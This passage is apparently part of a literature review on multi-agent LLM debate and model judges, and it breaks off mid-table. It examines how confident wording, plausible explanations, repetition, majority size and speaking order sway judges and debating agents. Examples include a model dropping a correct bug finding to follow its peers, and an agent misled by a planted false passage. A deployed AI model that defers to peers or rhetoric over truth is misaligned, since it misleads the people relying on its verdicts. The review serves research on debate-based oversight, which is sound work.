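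Suppose a judge gives one wrong verdict with a c of 0.736 and three right ones with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The plain override rate is 25%, while CW-POR is 0.736/2.436, or about 30%. If the wrong verdict had been the one with 0.3, CW-POR would be about 12%. When a judge is equally confident in all its verdicts, CW-POR equals the plain override rate, however high or low that confidence is. So a high CW-POR does not necessarily mean the judge was sure of its mistakes, although Agarwal and Khanna interpret it that way.

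They also varied the word limit from 30 to 300. For most models, CW-POR was lowest at around 90 to 120 words. They suggest that shorter answers leave out useful detail, while longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Because both agents had the same limit, the results don't show whether a judge prefers the longer of two answers.

The main difficulty is that the true answer was always neutral and the false one always forceful, so a judge who chose the false answer may have liked its style or may already have believed the misconception. One question is about a historic Spanish football club that has a white and black kit, helped found La Liga and has a name beginning with "Real". The right answer is Real Union, but a judge might choose the far more famous Real Madrid however the agents argued. To measure the effect of style, the experiment would also have needed neutral false answers and forceful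 true ones.

### Confident opponents

In peer debate, an agent may give up its answer because another agent sounds sure. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) reports debates between Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 questions about cause and effect. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score. If they disagreed, they criticised each other's reasoning for up to two more rounds. Both models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident.

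As Vamosi acknowledges, the models may have responded to the score itself, or more confident critiques may have contained better arguments. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, since the opponent may be more confident on an easier question and its argument easier to follow. Separating these explanations would require sending the same critique with different scores.

These debates raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and confidence alone probably does not explain the gains. The models were generally about as confident in their initial wrong answers as in their right ones, partly because the first speaker was instructed to be self-confident. If they had always adopted the answer with the higher confidence score, accuracy would probably not have risen so much. In 577 cases, debate also corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker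 had given with more than 90% confidence.

Some systems tell agents to give weight to confidence. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) instructs debaters to pay special attention to one another's confidence scores, which it says reflect reliability. An agent that defers to a high score in this setup is following instructions, so its deference isn't evidence that confidence sways agents without such instructions.

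Tone may matter less than these designs assume. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that instructions about tone changed how much agreement agents reported, but agents switched answers in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. Counting agreeable language would therefore exaggerate how often agents persuade each other to change answers.

### Changing only the confidence words

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closest to separating confidence from truth. Model judges compared a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. Each response had a neutral version, a confident version with added words such as "very confidently", and a hedged version with added words such as "I'm not sure". The researchers tested all nine combinations of these versions on 823 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often two of the five judges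 picked the right response in six of the combinations.

| Right response | Wrong response | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hedged | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 93.1% | 78.9% |
| Confident | Neutral | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Hedged | Confident | 90.3% | 52.2% |
| Hedged | Neutral | 88.3% | 46.8% |

When both responses had the same kind of wording, both judges clearly favoured the right one. When only the right response was hedged, GPT-4o chose it 5 points less often and Llama 30 points less often, so Llama chose the wrong response slightly more often than not. Both judges also preferred a neutral response to a confident one, so the main danger was that they would reject a true claim because an honest speaker expressed doubt.

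Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to these words, though not on every task. In a separate test, judges marked single answers against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers when they were neutral, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. Human judges were barely affected. Their accuracy was 87.3% for neutral and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they had the reference answer, so they did not need to rely on tone.

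Confident wording seems to influence people who have no reference answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI model's moral judgement about an image and a short text, along with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning had an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail, and the researchers varied the tone independently of these errors. Confident wording lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had almost no effect on whether they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system.

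This estimate covers both sound and faulty reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less inclined to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Either effect could matter in a debate, because an opponent or judge who doesn't look for errors won't expose a false claim.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people saw right and wrong chatbot answers paired with high or low confidence scores. The score accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in people's trust. People also rated right answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.77 against 3.62).

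Hedging can help people judge an AI's work if it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged whether an AI worker had placed puzzle pieces correctly. Hedged messages reduced the worker's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and people became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. When a threshold on the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges instead, apparent confidence fell to 56.6 without a similar improvement in people's judgements.

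### Length, jargon and persuasive style

Liu and colleagues used debates about detective stories to test how longer and more technical wording affects people's verdicts. They estimate that making one side wordier moved verdicts towards it by 11.1 percentage points, while adding jargon moved them by 7.2. Neither result is statistically significant on its own. The wordier versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect can't be attributed to length alone. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it than the others were (48% against 63%), which suggests people may discount such tricks when they notice them.

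A plausible explanation may influence model judges more than a persuasive style does. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. The image and answer stayed the same, while the explanation varied. Without an explanation, judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain explanation and 29.9% with a deliberately persuasive one.

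The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques, including threats. Three models, two of them also judges, rated these explanations as more rhetorical than the plain ones, but the ratings did not correlate with how much each technique misled the judges. Generic text that looked like an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. The specific support for an answer was apparently what misled them.

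Explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers. Cai and colleagues therefore separated a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept answers. They calculated

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. A plain explanation reduced the average rejection rate for right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. Using the averages for both kinds of answer, d′ rises slightly, from about 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations had lowered the judges' standard for accepting an answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

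This may be less of a problem in judged debate. A judge who hears an explanation for each of two answers still has to choose between them, so if the explanations make the judge more willing to accept both, the two effects could cancel out. The risk is greater with a lone adviser, or in a peer debate where only one agent gives reasons.

Style does not explain every mistake either. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 student solutions that a model judge had seriously misgraded. When the researchers rewrote the solutions in a standard format without changing the logic, 88.9% of the serious grading errors remained.

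### Crossing truth with wording

An experiment could settle the matter by presenting true and false claims in both plain and polished wording. The table gives invented figures for how often a judge or another agent keeps each kind of claim.

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | 70% | 80% |
| False claim | 50% | 65% |

The truth advantage here is 20 points with plain wording and 15 with polished wording, because polishing adds 10 points to true claims and 15 to false ones. Comparing only plain true claims with polished false ones, as in Agarwal and Khanna's design, would show a gap of 5 points, while comparing only polished true claims with plain false ones would show a gap of 30.

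The same results fit the formula

P(kept) = 0.50 + 0.20T + 0.15S − 0.05TS,

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and S is 1 for polished wording and 0 for plain. The last term shows whether polish helps both kinds of claim equally. It is negative here because polish helps false claims more.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built part of such a test for model judges. They took pairs of right and wrong answers and polished both answers in each pair, keeping the length within 20% of the original. In a separate version, they padded only the wrong answer, to about twice its length. A judge counted as robust on a pair only if it chose the right answer both before and after the change. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the most and least robust of the seven judges differed by 74 points when the wrong answer was padded. To measure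 the benefit of polish, the test would also need pairs in which only one answer is polished, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one.

Rewriting can change what a claim means. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), people checked 320 rewritten research ideas and found that 93.1% had kept their scientific substance. The other 7% could distort an experiment looking for an effect of a few points. The risk may be greater for false claims, because a model asked to improve the wording might also correct the error. Experimenters would therefore need to recheck the truth of every claim after rewriting it. They would also need to vary length and confidence words separately, since changing "may" to "does" alters both the tone and the claim.

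In a judged debate, the opponent should write a new reply to each version, which didn't happen in the debates about detective stories. In a peer debate, experimenters could insert each version into one agent's answer and record whether the other agents repeat the claim in the next round.

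## Repetition and the number of agents who hold a claim

A claim can appear several times in a debate because one agent repeats it, several agents reached it independently, or some agents copied it from others. The transcript may look similar in each case, but only independent agreement adds much evidence that the claim is true.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a reader has no other reason to favour either answer. The agent is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to answer yes when yes is right as when no is right. If the agent answers yes, Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's even starting odds by this ratio, giving odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% probability, that yes is right.

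If three such agents answer yes and their errors are independent, the reader multiplies by the ratio three times:

(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7.

The odds are then 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 93%. But if one agent answers yes and two others copy it, those two would have said yes whether the first agent was right or wrong, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 70%. The same is true if a single agent says yes three times.

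An agent may also check a peer's answer before adopting it. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 70% to about 78%. Agreement reached during a debate is therefore evidence only to the extent that agents accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. A reader who counts the final votes as independent assumes, without checking, that this difference is large.

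Agents that never communicate can still make the same errors. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, may all wrongly answer that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, because July is hot. Ten such answers would then be little more informative than one.

### Repetition and human belief

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested whether the effect keeps growing with more repetitions. In one experiment, 57 people rated how interesting they found some trivia statements, such as that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days. Each statement appeared up to 27 times. A week later, they rated the truthfulness of these statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

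| Times seen before | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once raised its rating by 0.62, and seeing it another 26 times added only 0.61. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, as it did in a similar experiment with up to nine repetitions. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

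Hassan and Barber used only true statements in their experiments, so they could not compare true claims with false ones. They cite earlier research in which repetition raised belief in unfamiliar true and false statements equally. If that also holds in a debate, the side that repeats its claims more has an advantage. Hassan and Barber also describe a study in which readers of a newspaper interview became suspicious when the speaker kept repeating a claim, which partly cancelled the benefit of repetition. Judges may be similarly suspicious because they know both debaters want to persuade them.

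People can also learn to discount repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants read posts supporting a claim in a mock social media feed. When there were few posts, people gave about the same weight to one source repeating itself as to several independent sources. As the number of posts grew, independent sources had more influence than a single repeated one. A debate among three or five agents may be too small for people to notice the difference.

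Widespread support matters less when somebody can demonstrate the right answer. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that groups solving mathematical problems often adopted the right answer even if only one or two members had it at first. On questions of judgement, groups usually followed the majority. Laughlin argued that a correct minority can prevail only if the group shares a way of reasoning and has enough information. Members who are wrong must also be able to recognise the right answer, and those who are right need the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Agents counting gems in a chest could meet these conditions, but an agent that is the only one to remember an obscure fact may be unable to show that it is true.

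### Repetition in language models

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models change their answers because others disagree or just because an answer appears in the text they read. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read six lines that all asserted the same answer, and answered again. The lines either had no speaker ("The answer is B") or were attributed to numbered people, named peers or a panel of experts. The table gives averages for six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

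| Speaker | Right answers abandoned after six wrong lines | Wrong answers corrected after six right lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

When Hu and Qu only asked the models to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3% of their right answers. Most of the effect therefore came from the asserted answer, with or without a speaker. The two columns are also nearly equal, so the lines worked about as well for wrong answers as for right ones. This comparison is rough, because models tend to start out wrong on harder questions and because the wrong lines always asserted the wrong answer the model already found most plausible.

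Hu and Qu then varied the number of lines shown to two of the models. A single line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of right answers, while one named speaker overturned 51.3%. Six copies of the line overturned 74.7%, and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. Hu and Qu conclude that repetition can mimic a majority. But repeating the line made it less effective, so its influence did not come from repetition. Repetition has the opposite effect on people. The models may have read an assertion with no speaker as information from the user.

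Results from other experiments differ on how much the number of agents matters. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), models conformed more as more participants gave the same wrong answer. When the participants gave different answers, adding more of them had little effect on the accuracy of Llama 3 8B. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested conformed to some extent, but often no more with ten other participants than with five. The models readily adopted an answer close to their own but almost never adopted a very different one. For stronger models, the plausibility of a claim may matter more than the number of agents who make it.

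### When agents only count answers

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for their finding that a vote without debate usually did as well as a debate. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 for January and 2 for July has a 60% chance of answering January. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

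Suppose five identical agents start with these weights. If four of them answer January, the weights become 7 and 3, and belief in January rises to 70%. If only two do, the weights become 5 and 5, and belief falls to 50%. On average three will answer January, so the expected belief after the round is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 60%, the same as before. In general,

E[p(i,t) | all beliefs after round t−1] = p(i,t−1),

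where p(i,t) is agent i's belief in the right answer after round t. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Individual debates can go well or badly, but the expected belief stays the same.

The result depends on two main assumptions. Agents must count every answer equally, whatever the reasoning behind it. Each agent's belief must also equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all read one another. Because a right answer and a wrong one each add 1, the model assumes that truth has no advantage. It shows what would happen if agents ignored the quality of arguments, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

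Debate can make the vote worse even if the average agent is as accurate as before. The table shows what happens to five independent agents, each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, under three simple rules.

| What the agents do after answering | Average agent is right | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their own answers | 70% | 84% |
| All adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random | 70% | 70% |
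| All adopt the majority answer | 84% | 84% |

The second rule is an extreme version of the model by Choi and colleagues. Once all agents agree, the vote can no longer cancel out individual errors. The third rule makes the average agent more accurate but leaves the vote unchanged. For the vote's accuracy to rise above 84%, agents would have to correct their own mistakes or recognise right answers that few others hold.

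Choi and colleagues report that average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds of their experiments. But some individual results are hard to reconcile with the idea that debate favours neither right nor wrong answers. On arithmetic, a single Qwen2.5 7B agent was right 81.4% of the time, and a vote among five without debate was right 99% of the time. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others, the vote was right only 67% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent scored 73.2%, and the vote scored 89% without debate and 85% after five rounds. Compared with the single-agent scores, debate apparently pulled the Qwen agents towards wrong answers and the Llama agents towards right ones.

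The model also implies that debate would help if right answers had more influence. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the known answers to stop agents from changing their minds once they were right. This raised accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68% after five rounds. They also tried rules that don't need known answers, such as letting agents keep any answer that matched the majority. The best of these averaged 76.3% over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 76.9% for a vote without debate.

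Several later papers drop the assumption that all answers count equally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers count for more and confidence is correlated with being right. In Ji's experiment, that correlation was only 0.10. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also form their own critique of what they read, and accuracy tends to rise if training has made those critiques favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the theorem by Choi and colleagues with a rival model, in which a single response that strongly reflects the right idea raises expected accuracy in the next round. The two results are compatible because agents in the rival model respond to the content of an answer.

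### Echoes

Agents that do consider content can still be misled by repetition. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe an agent that tries to infer the idea behind a question and the responses to it. The weight it gives to an idea θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ).

The agent multiplies the odds just as it would for the three independent agents, so it treats every response as new evidence even if some are copies. Suppose an agent initially favours January by 4 to 1, and each response arguing for July doubles the odds of July. After five responses, it favours July by 8 to 1. If four of the five were copies of the other one, the odds should have doubled only once, and the agent should still favour January by 2 to 1.

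Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows without limit, the leading idea stops changing from one round to the next. They also prove that as the number of similar responses grows without limit, the other responses and even the question lose their influence on the agents' answers. Their third result is that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. The first two results concern very large groups, so they don't show how strong these effects are among five agents.

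In an experiment, four models each read 11 responses, some of which gave an answer the researchers had picked at random. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. The effect was weaker when the model saw only the five most varied responses.

Estornell and Liu combined this filter with two other changes, dropping less relevant responses and having a model correct misconceptions. With GPT-3.5 agents, the combination raised accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions from 63% in ordinary debate to 69%. But some of the changes made results worse when used alone, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed. Removing similar responses could also reduce accuracy when most agents have reached the right answer independently.

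### What produces unanimity

In Shu's experiment, seven models judged whether programs were correct. They then had one round of debate, in which each model saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. The share of programs on which all seven agreed rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, with almost no gain in accuracy. In a slightly larger set of programs, 260 of the 270 changed verdicts (96.3%) moved towards the majority that the model had seen.

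Shu repeated the round with different information to find out how much of the agreement came from the models influencing one another. The table covers the 280 programs with complete results under every condition.

| What each model saw before judging again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| No verdicts, only a request for a second look | 83.6% |
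| The others' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Before the second judgement, 43.2% of the panels were unanimous. Most of the rise in unanimity occurred when the models simply took a second look, without any contact between them. Most of it didn't require reading the others' reasoning either, which added only 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1) compared with seeing their real verdicts alone. Even random verdicts produced a large rise, so such a rise is not evidence that the models learned anything from one another.

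The controls also suggest another reading of the 96.3% figure. Unanimity nearly doubled when models reconsidered alone, so most of those that changed their verdicts must have moved towards the majority, even though they could not see it. Many models in the full debate would presumably have made the same change without seeing any peers.

When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes moved towards the displayed majority, which Shu takes as evidence that the display steered them. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the displayed majority was "correct" about 99% of the time, ignoring ties. A model that switched from "incorrect" to "correct" for any reason would almost always have appeared to follow the majority. A test would be more convincing if the displayed majority were "correct" in half the cases and "incorrect" in the other half.

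Some models openly followed the majority. One had correctly found a bug but changed its answer after the debate, explaining, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

Unanimity also removed disagreement as a possible warning of error. Before the debate, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions were split votes, but after three rounds all 22 wrong decisions were unanimous. The warning was weak in this set of programs because most initial votes were split. By Shu's figures, about 9% of split decisions were wrong, compared with 7% of unanimous ones. Narrow splits were more informative, since across all 600 programs the majority was right in 65.3% of 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others. Many of the narrow splits are missing from the main comparison because some models' responses on them were unreadable.

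### What agents take from their peers

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. It tested three open models on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In the control condition, called reflection, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

To find out when agents change their minds, the researchers made them answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the one they eventually gave, counting only agents that went on to change their answers.

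| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In a debate, then, an agent has often in effect chosen its new answer before it writes its reasoning. By that point it has already read its peers' reasoning, so it may have recognised a good argument rather than followed them blindly.

Batra and colleagues also removed parts of the peers' responses. For Qwen, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of that answer relative to the agent's own by about 1.8, and reasoning without the final answer by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale they used, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

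Shu found that reasoning added much less, possibly because Shu gave the models only short extracts. Batra and colleagues may also have overestimated the effect of reasoning. An argument usually makes its conclusion obvious even without the last line, so some of the effect they attribute to reasoning could come from the answer it implies.

Agents also took into account how reliable a peer was said to be, as Bayes' rule requires. In all three models, whether a peer was described as having a strong or poor record influenced agents more than whether it was called a professor or a member of the public. Agents could not check these descriptions, however, so a false claim to a good record might have been just as influential.

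### Splits and shared errors

Batra and colleagues also looked at groups that began with a 2–1 split. These groups became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often in debate as in reflection. Those that became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma.

This is weaker evidence of majority pressure than it seems, because choosing one of the three agents at random and adopting its answer would favour the majority 67% of the time. The result for Llama is barely distinguishable from this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 80%. In groups that reached unanimity, majorities prevailed only somewhat more often than their share of the initial support would predict. The figures exclude groups that stayed divided.

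Debate also produced more unanimous errors than reflection. On questions with known answers, Qwen's agents all gave the same wrong answer 9.8% of the time after debate and 6.6% after reflection. For Llama, the rates were 19.2% and 11.8%, and for Gemma, the rate was 3.6 percentage points higher after debate. When Qwen's initial majority was wrong, all the agents ended up agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection. But unanimity also became more common for right answers, and debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear difference for Llama.

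To measure how much independent evidence remained, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of effective voters,

3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right. The result is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After three rounds of debate it was 1.07 for every model. After reflection it was between 1.27 and 1.62, well below 3 even without communication, because copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. Three agents agreeing after a debate were therefore worth little more than one.

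### Right and wrong answers with equal support

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, challenge the assumption that agents who change their answers during a debate are giving in to their peers. They used five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents initially disagreed. Each agent reconsidered the same first answer in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

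Agents changed 37% of their answers when reconsidering alone. When they kept an answer, they switched to a peer's 29.3% of the time after seeing their peers' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Those counts understate how readily agents accepted right answers, because many agents had no peer with the right answer. This was true of 49% of those that started out wrong and kept their answer when alone. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started out right with agents that started out wrong but had at least one peer with the right answer. They weighted the two groups so that their initial answers had the same distribution of support.

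| What agents saw | Adopted the right answer after starting wrong | Adopted a wrong answer after starting right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 33.12% | 24.37% | 8.75 points |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 40.42% | 32.09% | 8.33 points |

This is some of the most direct evidence that true answers have an advantage in peer debate when support is held equal. Both differences are statistically significant. Reading the peers' reasoning made agents more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers, but it did not increase the advantage of the right ones.

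The comparison holds constant how many peers shared an agent's initial answer, but not how many supported the answer it switched to. An agent with the right answer may face opponents who are split among several wrong answers, and they could be less persuasive than the same number of opponents who all agree. Agents may also have been more confident when their answers were right.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled the answers that an agent saw from its four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer gave the right answer, 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

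These figures allow a rough comparison of right and wrong answers with the same support. When one peer supported the right answer, the agent chose it 14.0% of the time. The agent chose a wrong answer with one supporter at most 10.8% of the time, since it chose the right answer in the other 89.2% of cases. With two peers on each side, it chose the right answer 61.2% of the time and the wrong one at most 38.8%. The right answer's advantage was therefore at least 22 percentage points when support was even, but may have been as little as 3 points when an answer had a single supporter. Agents rarely chose a right answer that only a minority supported, unlike Laughlin's mathematical groups, though many of these questions may have had answers that were harder to demonstrate.

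Discouraging agents from following their peers did not improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues picked out the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and instructed them to judge independently. These agents then made fewer harmful changes, but also fewer helpful ones.

The truth advantage among individual agents did not improve the group's final vote either. On the questions where agents disagreed, their average accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they read their peers' answers and reasoning in a full debate. Across all 4,900 questions in the study, the vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% after either procedure. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

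## Speaking order

Speaking order can give a side an advantage in three ways. Early speakers can influence what later speakers write, as when an agent reads the case for January before answering and adopts it. Readers can favour a text because it appears near the beginning or end of what they read. And the last speaker can make a claim that nobody has the chance to answer.

When the sides in a debate take turns, the side that speaks last has read the most and also comes last in the transcript, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each turn without seeing the other's turn for that round.

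| Effect | Debate in turns | Simultaneous debate |
|---|---|---|
| Early speakers influence later ones | Present | Absent within a round |
| Readers favour a text's position | Present | Present |
| The last claim goes unanswered | Helps one side | Open to both sides |

In simultaneous debate, both sides have the last word, so either can save a new claim for the final round, when the other can't reply to it. Liu and colleagues limited this problem in their turn-based debates about detective stories by banning new evidence from the final speeches.

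### Position on the page

Model judges often favour a position, but not always the same one. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of texts from a collection of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. In the cases where a judge chose the same position both times, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later position 794 times out of 795, GPT-4o-mini 273 times out of 300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68 times out of 106. On a different task in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Because a judge's bias can change between tasks, experimenters can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

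*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that concluded the debate. When debaters take turns, the reason for such a preference is harder to identify. GPT-3.5 may have preferred the last text it read, or it may have been persuaded by claims that nobody had answered.

### An advantage for the first speaker

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied peer debates in which agents speak in turns. Each team had one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, reading everything said so far, and the majority of their final answers decided the result. The strong agent spoke either first or last. The experiment used 798 multiple-choice questions and ten pairings of seven models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families.

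To measure influence, the researchers recorded each model's answer when it worked alone. They took the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the team later chose one of their two answers. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the team chose its answer.

| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
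| Accuracy of the team | 68.8% | 66.4% |

When the strong agent spoke last, its influence fell by 21 points, but the team's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Working alone, the strong models were right 62.3% of the time and the weak ones 41.3%. This 21-point gap comes entirely from questions on which they disagreed. If the strong agent had lost an extra fifth of these disputes regardless of who was right, the team's accuracy should have fallen by about a fifth of the gap, or more than 4 points. The actual fall was about half as large, so strong agents may have given up wrong answers more readily than right ones. This calculation is rough, partly because it ignores disputes that ended in a third answer.

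The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of speaking order from that of majority support. A strong agent that speaks last may already face two weak agents that agree, one of which has read the other's answer. Using three equally able agents with three different answers would test speaking order more cleanly.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues instructed the strong agent to be less agreeable when it spoke last. Its influence rose to 68.4% and the team's accuracy to 68.1%, close to the level reached when it spoke first. Giving the weak agents this instruction instead lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, so the remedy requires knowing which agent is more often right. Too much influence can also lower accuracy. Making the strong agent less agreeable and the weak agents more agreeable raised the strong agent's influence further, to 71.4%, but accuracy was only 67.2%.

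### A misinformed agent

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. In its debates, one of three agents read a short false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. That agent was not told to deceive, and the other two did not see the passage. All three were copies of the same model, either Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. The agents spoke in the same order throughout a debate, but the misinformed agent's place in that order varied at random from question to question.

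The adoption rate is the probability that an agent who disagreed with the misinformed agent in one round switches to the misinformed agent's answer in the next. The table shows the range of this rate across models and tasks between the first and second rounds.

| Misinformed agent's place | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| First | 0–17% |
| Second | 8–33% |
| Last | 24–62% |

In an earlier set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last. On the factual questions, agents seemed more willing to adopt its answer than that of an uninformed agent they disagreed with. The difference was 60 percentage points for Llama and 45 for GPT-OSS, but almost zero for GLM. Because the order was fixed, these debates alone might have misled researchers into thinking that false information had made the agent more persuasive.

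Becker and colleagues found that the choice of passages could not explain the difference. The difference disappeared when the misinformed agent's place in the speaking order varied. When this place varied, agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer between the first and second rounds less often than an uninformed agent's in all nine combinations of model and task, although two of these results could be due to chance. On the moral questions, for example, they adopted the misinformed agent's answer 20–25% of the time and an uninformed agent's 48–50% of the time.

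Part of the reason is that an uninformed agent who disagrees is usually right, so the fixed order hid what may be an advantage for true claims. The comparison does not measure that advantage cleanly, because an agent that disagrees with an uninformed peer is also more likely to be wrong, and so has more reason to switch.

The misinformed agent still did damage because it disagreed with the others far more often than an uninformed agent did, which gave it more chances to win them over. In some debates, the last speaker's final answer also became the group's answer, a rule the researchers call consensus. On the moral questions, a vote was more accurate than this rule for all three models, mainly because the rule let the misinformed agent decide whenever it spoke last, even if it had persuaded no one.

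### Putting the right answer last

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only the order of the answers in the prompt. They ran ordinary peer debates, in which ten copies of a model updated their answers at the same time, so no agent spoke before another. In the arrangement called Truth Last, all the right answers came after the wrong ones.

The table shows accuracy for five of the 27 combinations of model and task, compared with a vote among independent answers and with ordinary debate. The fourth column shows a version that does not require knowing the right answer.

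| Model and task | Vote, no debate | Ordinary debate | Most common answer last | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
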